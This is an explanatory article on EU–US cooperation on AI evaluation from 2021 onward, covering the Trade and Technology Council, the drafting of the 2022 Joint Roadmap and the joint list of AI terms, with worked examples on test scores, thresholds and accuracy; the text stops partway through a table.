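# EU–US technical cooperation on AI evaluation, from the Trade and Technology Council to 2025

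## The two sides, their institutions and what evaluation means

Between 2021 and 2024, the European Union and the United States tried to bring their methods of measuring and testing artificial intelligence closer together. Most of the work ran through the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum of ministers and commissioners supported by expert groups. From April 2024, two new public bodies, the EU AI Office in Brussels and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in the Department of Commerce, also began to deal with each other directly. Neither channel made binding law, and neither side intended them to. Officials hoped that engineers and regulators on both sides would use the same terms, trust the same kinds of test and be able to interpret one another's results.

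### AI evaluation

AI evaluation uses tests with a stated method to measure what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it and what harm it could cause. Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot could help a novice break into computers. A laboratory writes 100 small hacking exercises, each with a hidden password that the chatbot can recover only if its attack works. The exercises are the test, and the share the chatbot solves is the metric. Before starting, the laboratory also sets a threshold of 50%, above which the developer should add safeguards before release.

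Now let two laboratories run the exercises on the same model, and suppose that the model has a 30% chance of solving any one of them at a single try. Laboratory A allows one try per exercise and reports a score of about 30%, well under the threshold. Laboratory B allows five tries and counts an exercise as solved if any of them works. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17, so Laboratory B reports about 83% and the model is far over the line. Neither laboratory has made a mistake. A's figure is closer to what a casual user would get, B's to what a patient attacker would get. (With a real model the gap is usually smaller, because some exercises are easy for it every time and others are beyond it however often it tries.)

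Chance alone also affects the score. With 100 exercises and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100, about 4.6 percentage points, so two laboratories that follow the same procedure can easily report 26% and 35%. The score also depends on how the instructions are worded, which software tools the model may use, whether the company's safety filters are on, which version of the model is tested and who marks the answers. Headline figures rarely include these details, and a foreign agency can make little use of the number without them. Governments that want to rely on each other's results therefore have much to agree on before testing begins, starting with the definitions of the terms they use.

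### The Trade and Technology Council

The idea of a standing council came from the EU. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington dates the proposal to the first Trump administration, which ignored it. The European Commission tried again weeks after Joe Biden's election in 2020, and the US accepted. Negotiations on a full trade agreement had collapsed a few years earlier, and the Europeans wanted a forum with lower stakes. Brattberg (2024) writes in *Adaptation or Atrophy* that the EU hoped to improve trade and set joint standards for new technologies, while the Biden administration mainly wanted Europe's alignment on China.

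President Biden and the EU's leaders founded the TTC at their summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021. The White House's *U.S.-European Union Summit Statement* (2021) lists many goals for it, two of which bear directly on AI testing: avoiding new technical barriers to trade, and cooperating on compatible and international standards. The cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side, so neither could use the TTC to make the other change its laws. The leaders also announced a new arrangement outside the TTC between the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gave measurement scientists a separate link.

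Five people chaired the council. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* page lists Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's executive vice-presidents for competition and for trade, and, for the United States, Antony Blinken (secretary of state), Gina Raimondo (secretary of commerce) and Katherine Tai (trade representative). CEPA thought each side should have named a single leader, because responsibility became fragmented.

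Ten working groups did the detailed work between meetings, on subjects from export controls to clean technology. Working Group 1, on technology standards, handled AI standards. Its EU chairs, Thibaut Kleiner and Gwenole Cozigou, came from the Commission's departments for digital policy (DG CONNECT) and industry (DG GROW), according to the European Commission's (2022) notes from a public information session that March. The group received its first instructions at the opening meeting in Pittsburgh. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the co-chairs asked it to find ways to coordinate on standards for AI and other emerging technologies. All the later cooperation on evaluation grew out of a rather cautious line in the statement's annex on AI, which said that the two sides "intend to discuss measurement and evaluation tools", with accuracy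 and the reduction of bias as examples.

The ministers met six times:

| Meeting | Place | Date | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | 29 September 2021 | Joint statement |
| Second | Paris-Saclay, France | 16 May 2022 | Joint statement |
| Third | College Park, Maryland | 5 December 2022 | Joint statement |
| Fourth | Luleå, Sweden | 31 May 2023 | Joint statement |
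| Fifth | Washington, D.C. | 30 January 2024 | Separate readouts |
| Sixth | Leuven, Belgium | 4–5 April 2024 | Joint statement |

The Commission's timeline gives two-day spans for the second, fourth and fifth meetings, but the co-chairs gave a single date for the second (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, *EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2022) and for the fourth (U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council*, 2023). Szczepański (2024), in *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes the fifth as an interim meeting to prepare for the one in Leuven.

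None of these statements was legally binding. The clearest evidence is a cover note of 29 November 2022, which the Commission sent to member states with the draft statement for the third meeting and the attached Joint Roadmap, the TTC's plan for common work on AI evaluation. The note, at the head of the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), places the package under the EU's procedure "for non-binding instruments". In the US, Congress had no formal part in approving what the TTC agreed, so a new administration could let all of it lapse without repealing anything. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) briefing raised the question of whether results backed only by the executive, and not by a US law, would last.

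Observers disagreed about how much the TTC could achieve. CEPA called its concrete outputs minimal, mostly dialogues, principles and roadmaps. It partly blamed the summits held every six months, which set off a rush of announcements and left little time to think. Brattberg agreed with much of this but thought the TTC was useful at the technical level, especially on new subjects where neither side yet had clear rules. AI was only partly such a subject, because the EU had proposed a law in April 2021, two months before the TTC was set up.

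### A voluntary framework and a binding law

NIST is a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It develops test methods and helps write technical standards, but it has no regulatory power, so it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. Congress instructed it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to draw up guidance on the risks of AI, and NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns responsibility for risk, and under "map", it describes a system's setting and the people the system could harm. Evaluation belongs mainly under "measure", where the organisation tests the system and tracks what it finds. Under "manage", it decides what to do about the results. NIST set no general pass mark.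 In the hacking example, a company that followed the framework would pick a suitable test and metric and document both. The company would also decide how much risk to accept, unless a law or a customer had already decided it.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict requirements on uses it classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms build their own products on them. Every provider of such a model, with some exemptions for open-source releases, must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish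 a summary of the training data.

Providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk have additional obligations. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. They must also evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Few such protocols existed when legislators wrote this requirement, so the EU had a practical reason to take an interest in NIST's work.

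The two instruments were developed at the same time. In Pittsburgh in September 2021, the American co-chairs took formal note of the Commission's proposed law, and the European co-chairs took formal note of the framework NIST was developing.

### The EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) entry. The AI Act came into force about half a year later and gave the Commission the sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, a power the Office exercises. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists what the Commission can do: demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article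 101). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office is also tasked with developing tools and benchmarks for evaluation. It has more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Few of them test models, as the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

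The US AISI had a much weaker legal basis. Secretary Raimondo's Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which had given the department several tasks on AI testing and guidance. The institute was part of NIST and, like NIST, could not compel anyone to act. It tested models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. Because no act of Congress had established it, it was easy to alter, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, a House panel approved a bill to write the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. An Associated Press story from November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), uses a different name, the Center for Advancing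 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The AI Office enforces a law, while its American counterpart measures models and depends on developers' consent to access them. This difference has outlasted the change of administration. The White House completed a framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, and it too is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the public had still not seen the framework.

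In 2024, when the two bodies began to talk, they differed mostly in the powers they were expected to have. The duties for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. During the period of active cooperation, neither institute could use the AI Act to force a developer to give access to a model. But every developer knew that one of them would soon be able to, so a company that let the Americans test an unreleased model in 2024 had some reason to ask whether the findings might reach a future European regulator.

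### Timeline, 2021 to 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 15 June 2021 | EU and US leaders found the TTC in Brussels |
| 29 September 2021 | The TTC meets for the first time, in Pittsburgh, and puts AI evaluation on its agenda |
| 1 December 2022 | Date of the Joint Roadmap, which the third TTC meeting adopts four days later |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
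| 1 November 2023 | The US Department of Commerce announces the US AISI |
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission decides to create the EU AI Office |
| 4–5 April 2024 | The TTC meets for the sixth time, in Leuven; the AI Office and the US AISI agree on a Dialogue |
| July 2024 | The Dialogue opens |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act comes into force |
| November 2024 | An international network of government AI testing bodies meets for the first time, in San Francisco |
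| 20 January 2025 | The second Trump administration takes office |
| June 2025 | The US AISI becomes CAISI |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |

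## Writing the Joint Roadmap of December 2022

Fourteen months after the Pittsburgh statement, which contained a single line on measurement tools, the EU and US had a Joint Roadmap and planned three expert groups to carry it out. Several drafts have become public. Across these drafts, the plan became more structured but lost some of its more demanding commitments.

### From Pittsburgh to Paris-Saclay

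Two weeks before the Pittsburgh meeting, EU member states received a draft of the AI statement, attached to the Council of the EU's *Trade and Technology Council WG1*, a working paper of 15 September 2021. In the draft, the two sides "agree" to discuss measurement tools, which is slightly firmer than "intend" in the final version. The draft also included a second measurement project, a "common toolkit" for measuring and evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition, which would have given engineers a particular technology to work on together. The statement the White House published after the meeting omits the toolkit, and the later plan contains nothing like it.

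At the second TTC meeting, at Paris-Saclay in May 2022, the co-chairs announced a dedicated AI subgroup because AI cut across several of the ten working groups. They asked it to write a "joint roadmap on evaluation and measurement tools for trustworthy AI and risk management". ("Trustworthy AI" was the usual term for systems that are reliable, safe, fair and secure.) The annex to the Council's statement already listed most of what the Roadmap would contain: a shared hub of metrics and methods, compatible approaches to managing risk, and common terms. NIST, the Commission and standards experts had by then begun working together on the groundwork. The co-chairs asked only for a draft by the next ministerial meeting, but the subgroup delivered a finished text.

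Reactions in May were mildly favourable. Sebastien Krier, an AI policy expert at Stanford University, said in Science|Business' *EU and US edge closer together on AI* (2022) that the plan went "a bit further than broad high-level commitments". He explained that by measurement tools the two sides meant ways of checking a system's error rate or testing how fair it is. The same article noted that neither side had promised to use the other's tools. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a think tank in Washington, wanted the TTC instead to prohibit uses such as facial surveillance, which the Roadmap does not do.

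### The drafts of November 2022

The Commission needed the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, to endorse the package before the ministers met on 5 December, so drafts circulated among the national delegations. At least one leaked, and on 22 November Table.Media's *TTC* (2022) reported that the French news portal Contexte had published it. Two drafts of the AI text, dated 7 and 25 November, can be compared with the final version of 1 December, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022).

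The drafters made their biggest cut early, when they removed the plan for testbeds, which are set-ups in which testers can run systems under controlled conditions. In the text of 7 November, attached to the Council of the EU's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022), the long-term objective for the work on risks was to "develop testbeds and conduct interoperable benchmarks and evaluations of AI risk". By 25 November, the objective was to "create benchmarks and evaluations", which studies of AI incidents might inform. The testbeds had been the item closest to joint testing, because a testbed needs machines, money and access to the systems under test, whereas two governments can write a benchmark together and then each use it at home.

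They also changed a short-term objective on standards. The earlier draft would have promoted experts' participation in "respective regional standardisation efforts", which might have helped Americans join European standards bodies. The later draft refers to international bodies, in which both sides already took part.

Other edits made the text franker or more exact. On 7 November the drafters conceded that the two sides might disagree about who is responsible for assessing risk. By 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had added the larger disagreement, over the balance between regulation and voluntary measures, and a sentence on why AI is hard to test. That sentence mentions the "emergent capabilities" of large deep learning systems, meaning abilities that appear as systems grow without anyone specifically building them in. The drafters also changed a "catalog" of risks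 to a "tracker" based partly on data about real incidents.

Member states received the 25 November text in a Council of the European Union document dated 29 November. The file name of one copy marks it as rejected by Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. The ambassadors' reasons remain unclear, but the AI text is an unlikely cause. The document shows only two disputed phrases in the whole Roadmap, and both disputes were between the EU and the US.

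One phrase concerned international standards. Both sides aimed to base their technical rules on such standards where appropriate, "without prejudice to the specificities and needs of their respective legal systems". The US wanted to add "in relation to standardisation", which had been in the 7 November text. This would have narrowed the exception, so that only the peculiarities of a side's standards system could excuse it from using an international standard. The other phrase concerned the shared hub, whose contents were not to prejudge the two sides' activities. The EU wanted this to read "regulatory activities". The final text includes "regulatory" but not "in relation to standardisation". Neither phrase affected any of the planned tasks, but both outcomes suited the EU, which was preparing a law.

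The ministers' own paragraph about the Roadmap had no disputed wording, and they adopted it unchanged. Other parts of the package were far less settled. Passages on economic coercion, health data and the testing of machinery were still in brackets. The passage on the Inflation Reduction Act, a US law with large subsidies for American-made electric cars, was only a placeholder promising some commitment to address EU concerns. European governments were preoccupied with this dispute. On 23 November the Commission told the ambassadors that it would not be settled in time, according to Agence Europe's *Europeans get impatient over US Inflation Reduction Act*, and trade ministers discussed it again two days later (Council of the EU, 2022).

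The final version, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-US Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), replaces the placeholder with a sentence acknowledging the EU's concerns. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2022) lists this third revision for the ambassadors' meeting on the evening of 2 December as an item needing no discussion. Every delegation voted in favour on 5 December, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2022).

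All this evidence is indirect. The brackets marked differences with Washington, so they would not necessarily show a member state's objection to the AI text. But a serious objection would probably have changed the Roadmap, and the edits made between 25 November and 1 December are nearly all stylistic.

### Three strands and three expert groups

The Roadmap has a seven-page plan and a four-page appendix on how each side approaches AI risk. It divides the work into three strands, each with its own expert group. The order of the strands matters because the drafters expected common terms to make measurements comparable, which would in turn make risk assessments comparable.

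The first group was to work on terms, including "risk", "harm" and "robustness". The drafters wanted it to start from definitions that international bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already produced.

The second group was responsible for standards and tools. A technical standard is a published document that sets out requirements, test methods or guidance, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to the appendix, international standards were worth American attention because the EU planned to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with "harmonised" standards from European standards bodies, which can adopt a suitable international standard and propose it as a European one. A test method agreed at ISO could thus end up helping companies comply with EU law. The group was to begin with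 standards on trustworthiness, bias and risk management. The two sides also thought they could cooperate on the research done before a standard is written, when nobody yet knows which test method works.

The Joint Roadmap took its broad definition of tools from the OECD. It covered any structured method, whether technical, procedural or educational, that helps make an AI application trustworthy, so checklists and training courses would count as well as testing software. The main planned product was the shared hub, a public online collection of metrics and methods with agreed criteria for inclusion. Studies of existing tools from companies, universities, open-source developers and others would show where the two sides' methods overlapped and where there were gaps.

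The third group was to monitor and measure risks. Its tracker would cover known and emerging risks, and the group would add to it as people put AI to new uses or learned more about its harms. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council also wanted the tracker to include compound risks, which arise when several systems interact. In our hacking example, a chatbot that finds weaknesses in software and another that writes convincing emails might each look tolerable when tested separately, but an attacker could do far more damage by combining them. The group was also responsible for the tests and evaluations.

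| Area | Short-term objectives | Long-term objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Set up the three expert groups; write a work plan for each; plan consultations and workshops | Hold expert workshops; review progress and update the Roadmap if needed; share its results |
| Terms | Map the terms in key EU and US documents and in international standards | Develop or revise a shared understanding of them |
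| Standards | Survey international standards of interest and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation; encourage experts to take part | Organise cooperation on the chosen items; support experts who develop or apply the standards |
| Tools | Agree on a process for selecting and revising tools; set criteria for judging them | Choose metrics and methods for the shared hub; keep it up to date |
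| Risks | Settle the aims and method for tracking existing risks; choose a research method for testing emerging ones | Create benchmarks and evaluations; forecast emerging and future risks |

Nearly everything in the middle column is preparation. A group could meet all its short-term objectives without testing an AI system or putting a metric online.

### "Interoperable" tests and the limits of accuracy

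The Roadmap uses the word "interoperable" throughout but never defines it. The term comes from engineering, where two devices are interoperable if they can work together even though different companies built them. Applied to tests, it seems to mean that each side keeps its own procedures but can read and use the other's results. The Roadmap is not quite consistent on this, since it also expresses the hope that a shared repository would bring "uniformity of risk measurements", which implies that both sides would measure in the same way.

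The two laboratories from the hacking example illustrate the weaker sense of interoperability. Laboratory A allows one try per exercise and reports 30%, while Laboratory B allows five and reports 83%. A can do little with B's headline figure alone, but if B also publishes a log of every attempt, A can count the successes, about 150 in 500 tries, and recover its own figure of 30%. It is harder for A to recover B's figure, because A made only one attempt at each exercise and cannot tell which ones the model would have solved on a later try. Interoperability in this sense requires the laboratories to agree beforehand on what they will record, but not on one procedure or on the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

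The Roadmap lists several uses for evaluations, including strengthening research, supporting standards and informing consumers. It also mentions "compliance tests", which mattered more to the EU because it was writing the law that companies would have to comply with.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council held that an accuracy figure alone cannot show whether a system is "acceptable to deploy", because testers have to judge accuracy against the setting in which the system operates and the harms and benefits that could result.

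A program that sorts 1,000 job applicants into suitable and unsuitable might be right about 900 of them, an accuracy of 90%. If 800 applicants are under 50 and 200 are older, the program could be wrong about 40 of the younger group (5%) and 60 of the older one (30%), a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure. The figure also doesn't show what kind of mistake the program makes. Wrongly inviting a weak candidate to an interview wastes an hour, and the interviewer can correct the error, but a good candidate who is wrongly rejected may miss out on a job, and probably nobody will ever notice. The same 90% accuracy would not be a concern in a program that recommends films.

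Both sides had already built this reasoning into their own documents. NIST's draft framework, which the appendix summarises, defined risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. The Commission's proposal classified uses of AI by their purpose and by the severity and probability of possible harm. Accuracy indicates how often a system goes wrong but not how serious the errors are, so the drafters expected new joint tests to cover other characteristics of trustworthy systems. The draft of 7 November had also included an instruction for testers to take account of "the applicable legal framework", but that phrase had disappeared by 25 November. Its removal probably made the passage easier for both sides to share, since the applicable law differed between them.

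### What the plan left open

The Joint Roadmap protected each side's freedom to regulate in several places. It said that the EU and the US "may have different views on regulatory approaches", which understates the difference between a binding law on one side and a voluntary framework on the other. The planned activities were meant to be compatible with whatever laws and policies each side adopted. The contents of the shared hub could not "constrain or prejudge" either side's regulatory activities, so regulators on either side could reject or ignore a metric from the hub.

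Officials from NIST and DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, repeated the point when they presented the plan to outside groups at an event before the fourth TTC meeting. The European Commission's one-page summary, *TTC Working Group 1*, records the message that the two sides were "retaining full autonomy" and that the "TTC will not produce standards". The second strand therefore depended on standards bodies. The two governments could encourage experts to attend ISO meetings and could share information beforehand, but a standards body had to agree on any standard.

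The audience asked about ChatGPT, about bringing in human rights expertise and about what the groups could realistically achieve by the next ministerial meeting. The last question was a good one, because the Roadmap sets no deadlines. It attaches no dates to "short-term" or "long-term", and even the promised review of progress is a long-term objective. It also has no budget and names no agency or official responsible for any task. Its usual verbs are "intend", "aim" and "expect". The plan was therefore easy to agree on but hard to enforce, since there was no date to miss or budget to exceed. The only real deadlines were the next ministerial meeting and joint statement, due within about half a year.

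### How contemporaries judged it

The first assessments were more favourable to the Roadmap than to the meeting that adopted it. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in the week of the meeting, Omaar called the plan "a solid effort" in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*. She approved of its modest aim, which she read as making the two sides' policies work together through a shared understanding of key terms, rather than harmonising their regulation.

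Omaar saw standards as the "litmus test" for the TTC. She argued that European officials talked about working with the United States on technology standards while Europe excluded experts from foreign firms that had contributed constructively to European standards for years. She expected the TTC to prove itself by following through on this point. The change in the drafts from "regional" to "international" bodies suggests that following through would be difficult. The adopted Roadmap does not commit the EU to open its own standards bodies to anyone, so the two sides could carry out every item on standards without addressing her complaint.

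Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, went further in her praise and called the December meeting "a pivotal moment". She thought the meeting's failures elsewhere had helped officials make substantial progress on AI, because the contentious subjects were largely set aside. The ministers had not addressed the dispute over electric-car subsidies, and Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, stayed away because the agenda gave it too little time. Critics graded the outcome "F". Her account fits the drafts, in which the AI text was close to finished while much else was still in brackets. It also suggests a less flattering explanation, that the Roadmap was easy to agree on because it required so little of either side.

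Jeanmaire hoped most for the forecasting of future risks, because governments were struggling to keep up with AI and had done little to prepare for crises it might cause in cybersecurity, finance or public information. The Roadmap, however, lists forecasting last among its long-term objectives. She also overstated progress on the shared hub, describing it as already launched when the two sides had only stated an intention to build it.

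She had doubts about the plan's execution. It was non-binding, and reliable technical standards for AI would be difficult to write. Even with good standards, she warned, the most advanced systems might be unable to meet them, and testing whether they did would also be hard. She also said the process in December had "lacked transparency", though the ministers said they had "collected perspectives from relevant stakeholders" for the Roadmap. She noted reports that Washington was pressing the EU to soften its rules for general-purpose AI, just as ChatGPT was making such rules more likely.

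Businesses were also impatient. On the day of the meeting, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Welcomes TTC Progress and Urges Greater Ambition* (2022) applauded progress on AI, among other subjects, but said that the Chamber, American companies' main lobby, was "increasingly concerned" about the TTC's ability to produce results. Results on AI now depended on the three expert groups. The group on terms had the most clearly defined first task, which was to compare what the words in the two sides' documents meant.

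## Agreeing on shared terms

On 31 May 2023, six months after adopting the Joint Roadmap with its instruction to map key terms, the ministers met in Luleå and published a list of 65 definitions from the group on terms. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement* describes the list as a draft report, and the experts called it preliminary. They issued a second edition for the Leuven meeting in April 2024.

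In *Enhancing Transatlantic Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2023), published the same month as the first edition, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE urged the two sides to develop shared terms but noted that an international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, was already out. The experts took several definitions from the standard, including "supervised learning", although they cited its draft.

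### How the experts built the list

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* sets out the experts' method at the start. To choose terms, they first asked whether each one was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation between the EU and the US.

Next they sorted the candidates. A term was "foundational" if it mattered to both sides and both had defined it, and "pending" if lawmakers or other institutions were still working on its definition. For each foundational term they put an EU definition beside a US one and looked for common ground. They then wrote a joint definition, by adopting one side's text, combining the two or drafting their own. The 65 results fall into five clusters:

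| Cluster | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | machine learning, data poisoning, synthetic data |
| Measurement | 6 | accuracy, test, evaluation |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | algorithm, large language model, scalability |
| Governance | 2 | auditability, standard |
| Trustworthy | 21 | robustness, safety, reliability |

The side-by-side comparison had gaps. The EU column has no definition in 22 entries and the US column has none in another five, so the experts had only one text to work from for about two-fifths of the terms. Most of the EU definitions are not from EU law, and many come from a self-assessment checklist by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The US definitions come from sources including NIST, a think tank's glossary and a software company's website. For "profiling", both columns have the same passage from the EU's data protection regulation.

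The European and American definitions sometimes describe different things. For "attack", the experts chose the American text, which covers any action that makes a machine learning system malfunction. The European text explains only model inversion, a way of recovering training data from a trained model.

### Robustness, safety and reliability

These three terms show the different ways in which the experts settled a definition.

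| Term | EU column | US column | Joint definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Technical robustness suited to the application, plus due regard for the system's social setting | Keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances | Both meanings, with the US wording for the technical one |
| Safety | Reducing the risk of accidents caused by mistakes in building a machine-learning system | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The US column's text, from an ISO document |
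| Reliability | Behaving as expected, even on new inputs | Closeness of first estimates to later ones | The EU column's text |

The technical half of "robustness" is fairly easy to test. With the program from the previous section, which sorts 900 of 1,000 job applications correctly, a tester could change the layout of the applications, run the program again and see how far its accuracy falls below 90%. The social half requires that the system "duly takes into account the context and environment" in which it operates. A tester might ask whether the program still makes sense in a country where applicants hold different school certificates, but the definition has no metric or procedure for answering this, so somebody would have to make a judgment. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the joint definition when reporting on robustness and still have examined quite different things.

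The EU column's text for "safety" comes from Dario Amodei and other US-based researchers. They were concerned with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that can arise when developers give a system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns or make other errors in building it. The ISO wording defines safety by the outcome, whatever the cause. In the hacking example, a chatbot that helps a user break into a company's computers is doing what the user asked. That is hardly an accident in Amodei's sense, but it does endanger property, so the ISO wording fits tests for misuse much better. The ISO wording also leaves out some harms. A person who is unfairly turned down for a job has not obviously suffered harm to life, health or property, so a tester would have to record the problem under "discrimination" instead.

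The American text on "reliability", which comes from the OECD, suits official statistics better than AI, because a program that makes the same mistake on every run would satisfy it. The EU wording, which the experts adopted, requires a system to behave as expected even on inputs "on which it has not been trained or tested earlier". This would matter more to a buyer but is harder to establish, since a laboratory can test only a sample of the inputs that a system will meet. It also overlaps with robustness, because an unfamiliar input is a change of circumstances, and the experts did not define the boundary between the two.

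### The words for testing

The measurement cluster matters most for AI evaluation, and it is the most one-sided part of the list. Five of its six terms have no EU definition, and the experts took the joint text for all five from the US National Security Commission on AI, which had advised Congress and the president.

In that text, a test is a technical operation that determines a product's characteristics or performance by a specified procedure. Evaluation is the "systematic determination of the extent to which an entity meets its specified criteria", so a laboratory cannot evaluate a product without criteria. Running the chatbot through 100 hacking exercises is a test, and evaluation begins when the laboratory compares the score with its threshold of 50%. The joint definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which people often call the whole process an evaluation.

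The cluster also separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. If the specification for the recruitment program demands only 90% accuracy, the program passes verification. It could still fail validation for an employer who needs to treat older applicants fairly, because it makes far more mistakes about them.

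"Accuracy" is the only measurement term with text in both columns. The 2023 definition combined an OECD phrase about closeness to true values with a longer European explanation, which included the informal formula "the fraction of predictions the model got right". In 2024 the experts kept the OECD phrase, with its reference to what "the statistics were intended to measure", but cut the formula, so testers can no longer calculate anything from the shorter definition.

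### Forty-one pending terms

Annex A of the first edition lists 41 pending terms, without definitions. They include "artificial intelligence" itself, "foundation models", "training data", "testing data", "provider", "user", "misuse", "incident", "harm" and "risk". Many are words for the companies and duties that an AI law has to specify, which helps explain why the governance cluster has only two entries.

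"Risk" is the most awkward omission from the defined terms. The experts' first test for a term was whether it is essential to a risk-based approach, which "risk" clearly is. In the Joint Roadmap, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council had named nine key terms as examples of what the two sides should define. The experts defined five of them (trustworthy, bias, robustness, safety and security) and put "risk" and "harm" on the pending list. The other two, "risk threshold" and "interpretability", appear on neither list.

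This also affects the entries the experts completed. Under the joint definition, a safe system does not lead to a state in which life or property is "endangered", but nearly everything carries some danger, and the list has no shared way to express how much is too much. The 50% line in the hacking example is a simple risk threshold. Two governments that wanted to compare their thresholds would have found no joint term for them.

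In May 2023 the AI Act was still going through the EU's institutions, so the experts left out words under discussion there or in the US "in order not to interfere". Even a non-binding definition could have interfered, because negotiators could have quoted it at each other. The meaning of "artificial intelligence" was especially delicate, since it would decide which products the Act covered. CEPA's *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence* describes an American paper, sent before the TTC's third meeting, that proposed a narrower definition than the draft Act's. The Europeans already disagreed among themselves about the text.

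Consumer organisations objected to joint definitions in *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (February 2023). They pointed out that EU laws on product safety and chemicals already defined "safety" and "risk", that only the EU's Court of Justice could interpret such terms, and that "harm" was a matter for national laws and courts. The AI Act, or the technical standards that followed it, would add further definitions. They argued that the TTC might pre-empt legislators on both sides if it acted first, and called it "not the right forum" for defining key concepts of EU legislation.

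The pending list partly met this objection. It protected "risk" and "harm", but the experts still defined "safety", "bias" and "discrimination". The consumer groups feared that a narrow joint definition of "bias" would miss some kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses. The 2023 text gave them some grounds for this fear, because it described harmful bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" with unfair outcomes. If the recruitment program's task is to predict whom past managers would have hired, it could do this without error and still shut out older people because the managers did. In 2024 the experts redefined bias as a system's "differential treatment of different groups", which covers that case.

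The division between defined and pending terms was not very consistent. "Validation" is on both lists, perhaps because it has two meanings. In the measurement cluster it means confirming that a system suits its intended use, but developers also use "validation data", set aside to check and adjust a model during development. The experts defined "human rights impact assessment" but left "fundamental rights impact assessment" pending, and their definition of "model training" relies on "training data", another pending term.

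### The call for input and the second edition

The experts had promised to consult outsiders after the Luleå meeting, and the consultation opened almost five months later, on 27 October 2023. The European Commission (2023) collected comments through an online form until 24 November and said it would publish them. NIST ran a parallel call in the United States. Together they received 34 contributions.

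The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* describes how the experts handled the comments. They first removed those that were off topic or about pending terms. The remaining comments addressed 41 of the 65 definitions and suggested new ones. The experts rejected the proposals on 14 terms, mostly on the basis of their two original questions. They worked on the other 27 and amended 24 of them.

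| What happened to the 65 original terms | Number |
|---|---|
| Outsiders commented and the experts amended the definition | 24 |
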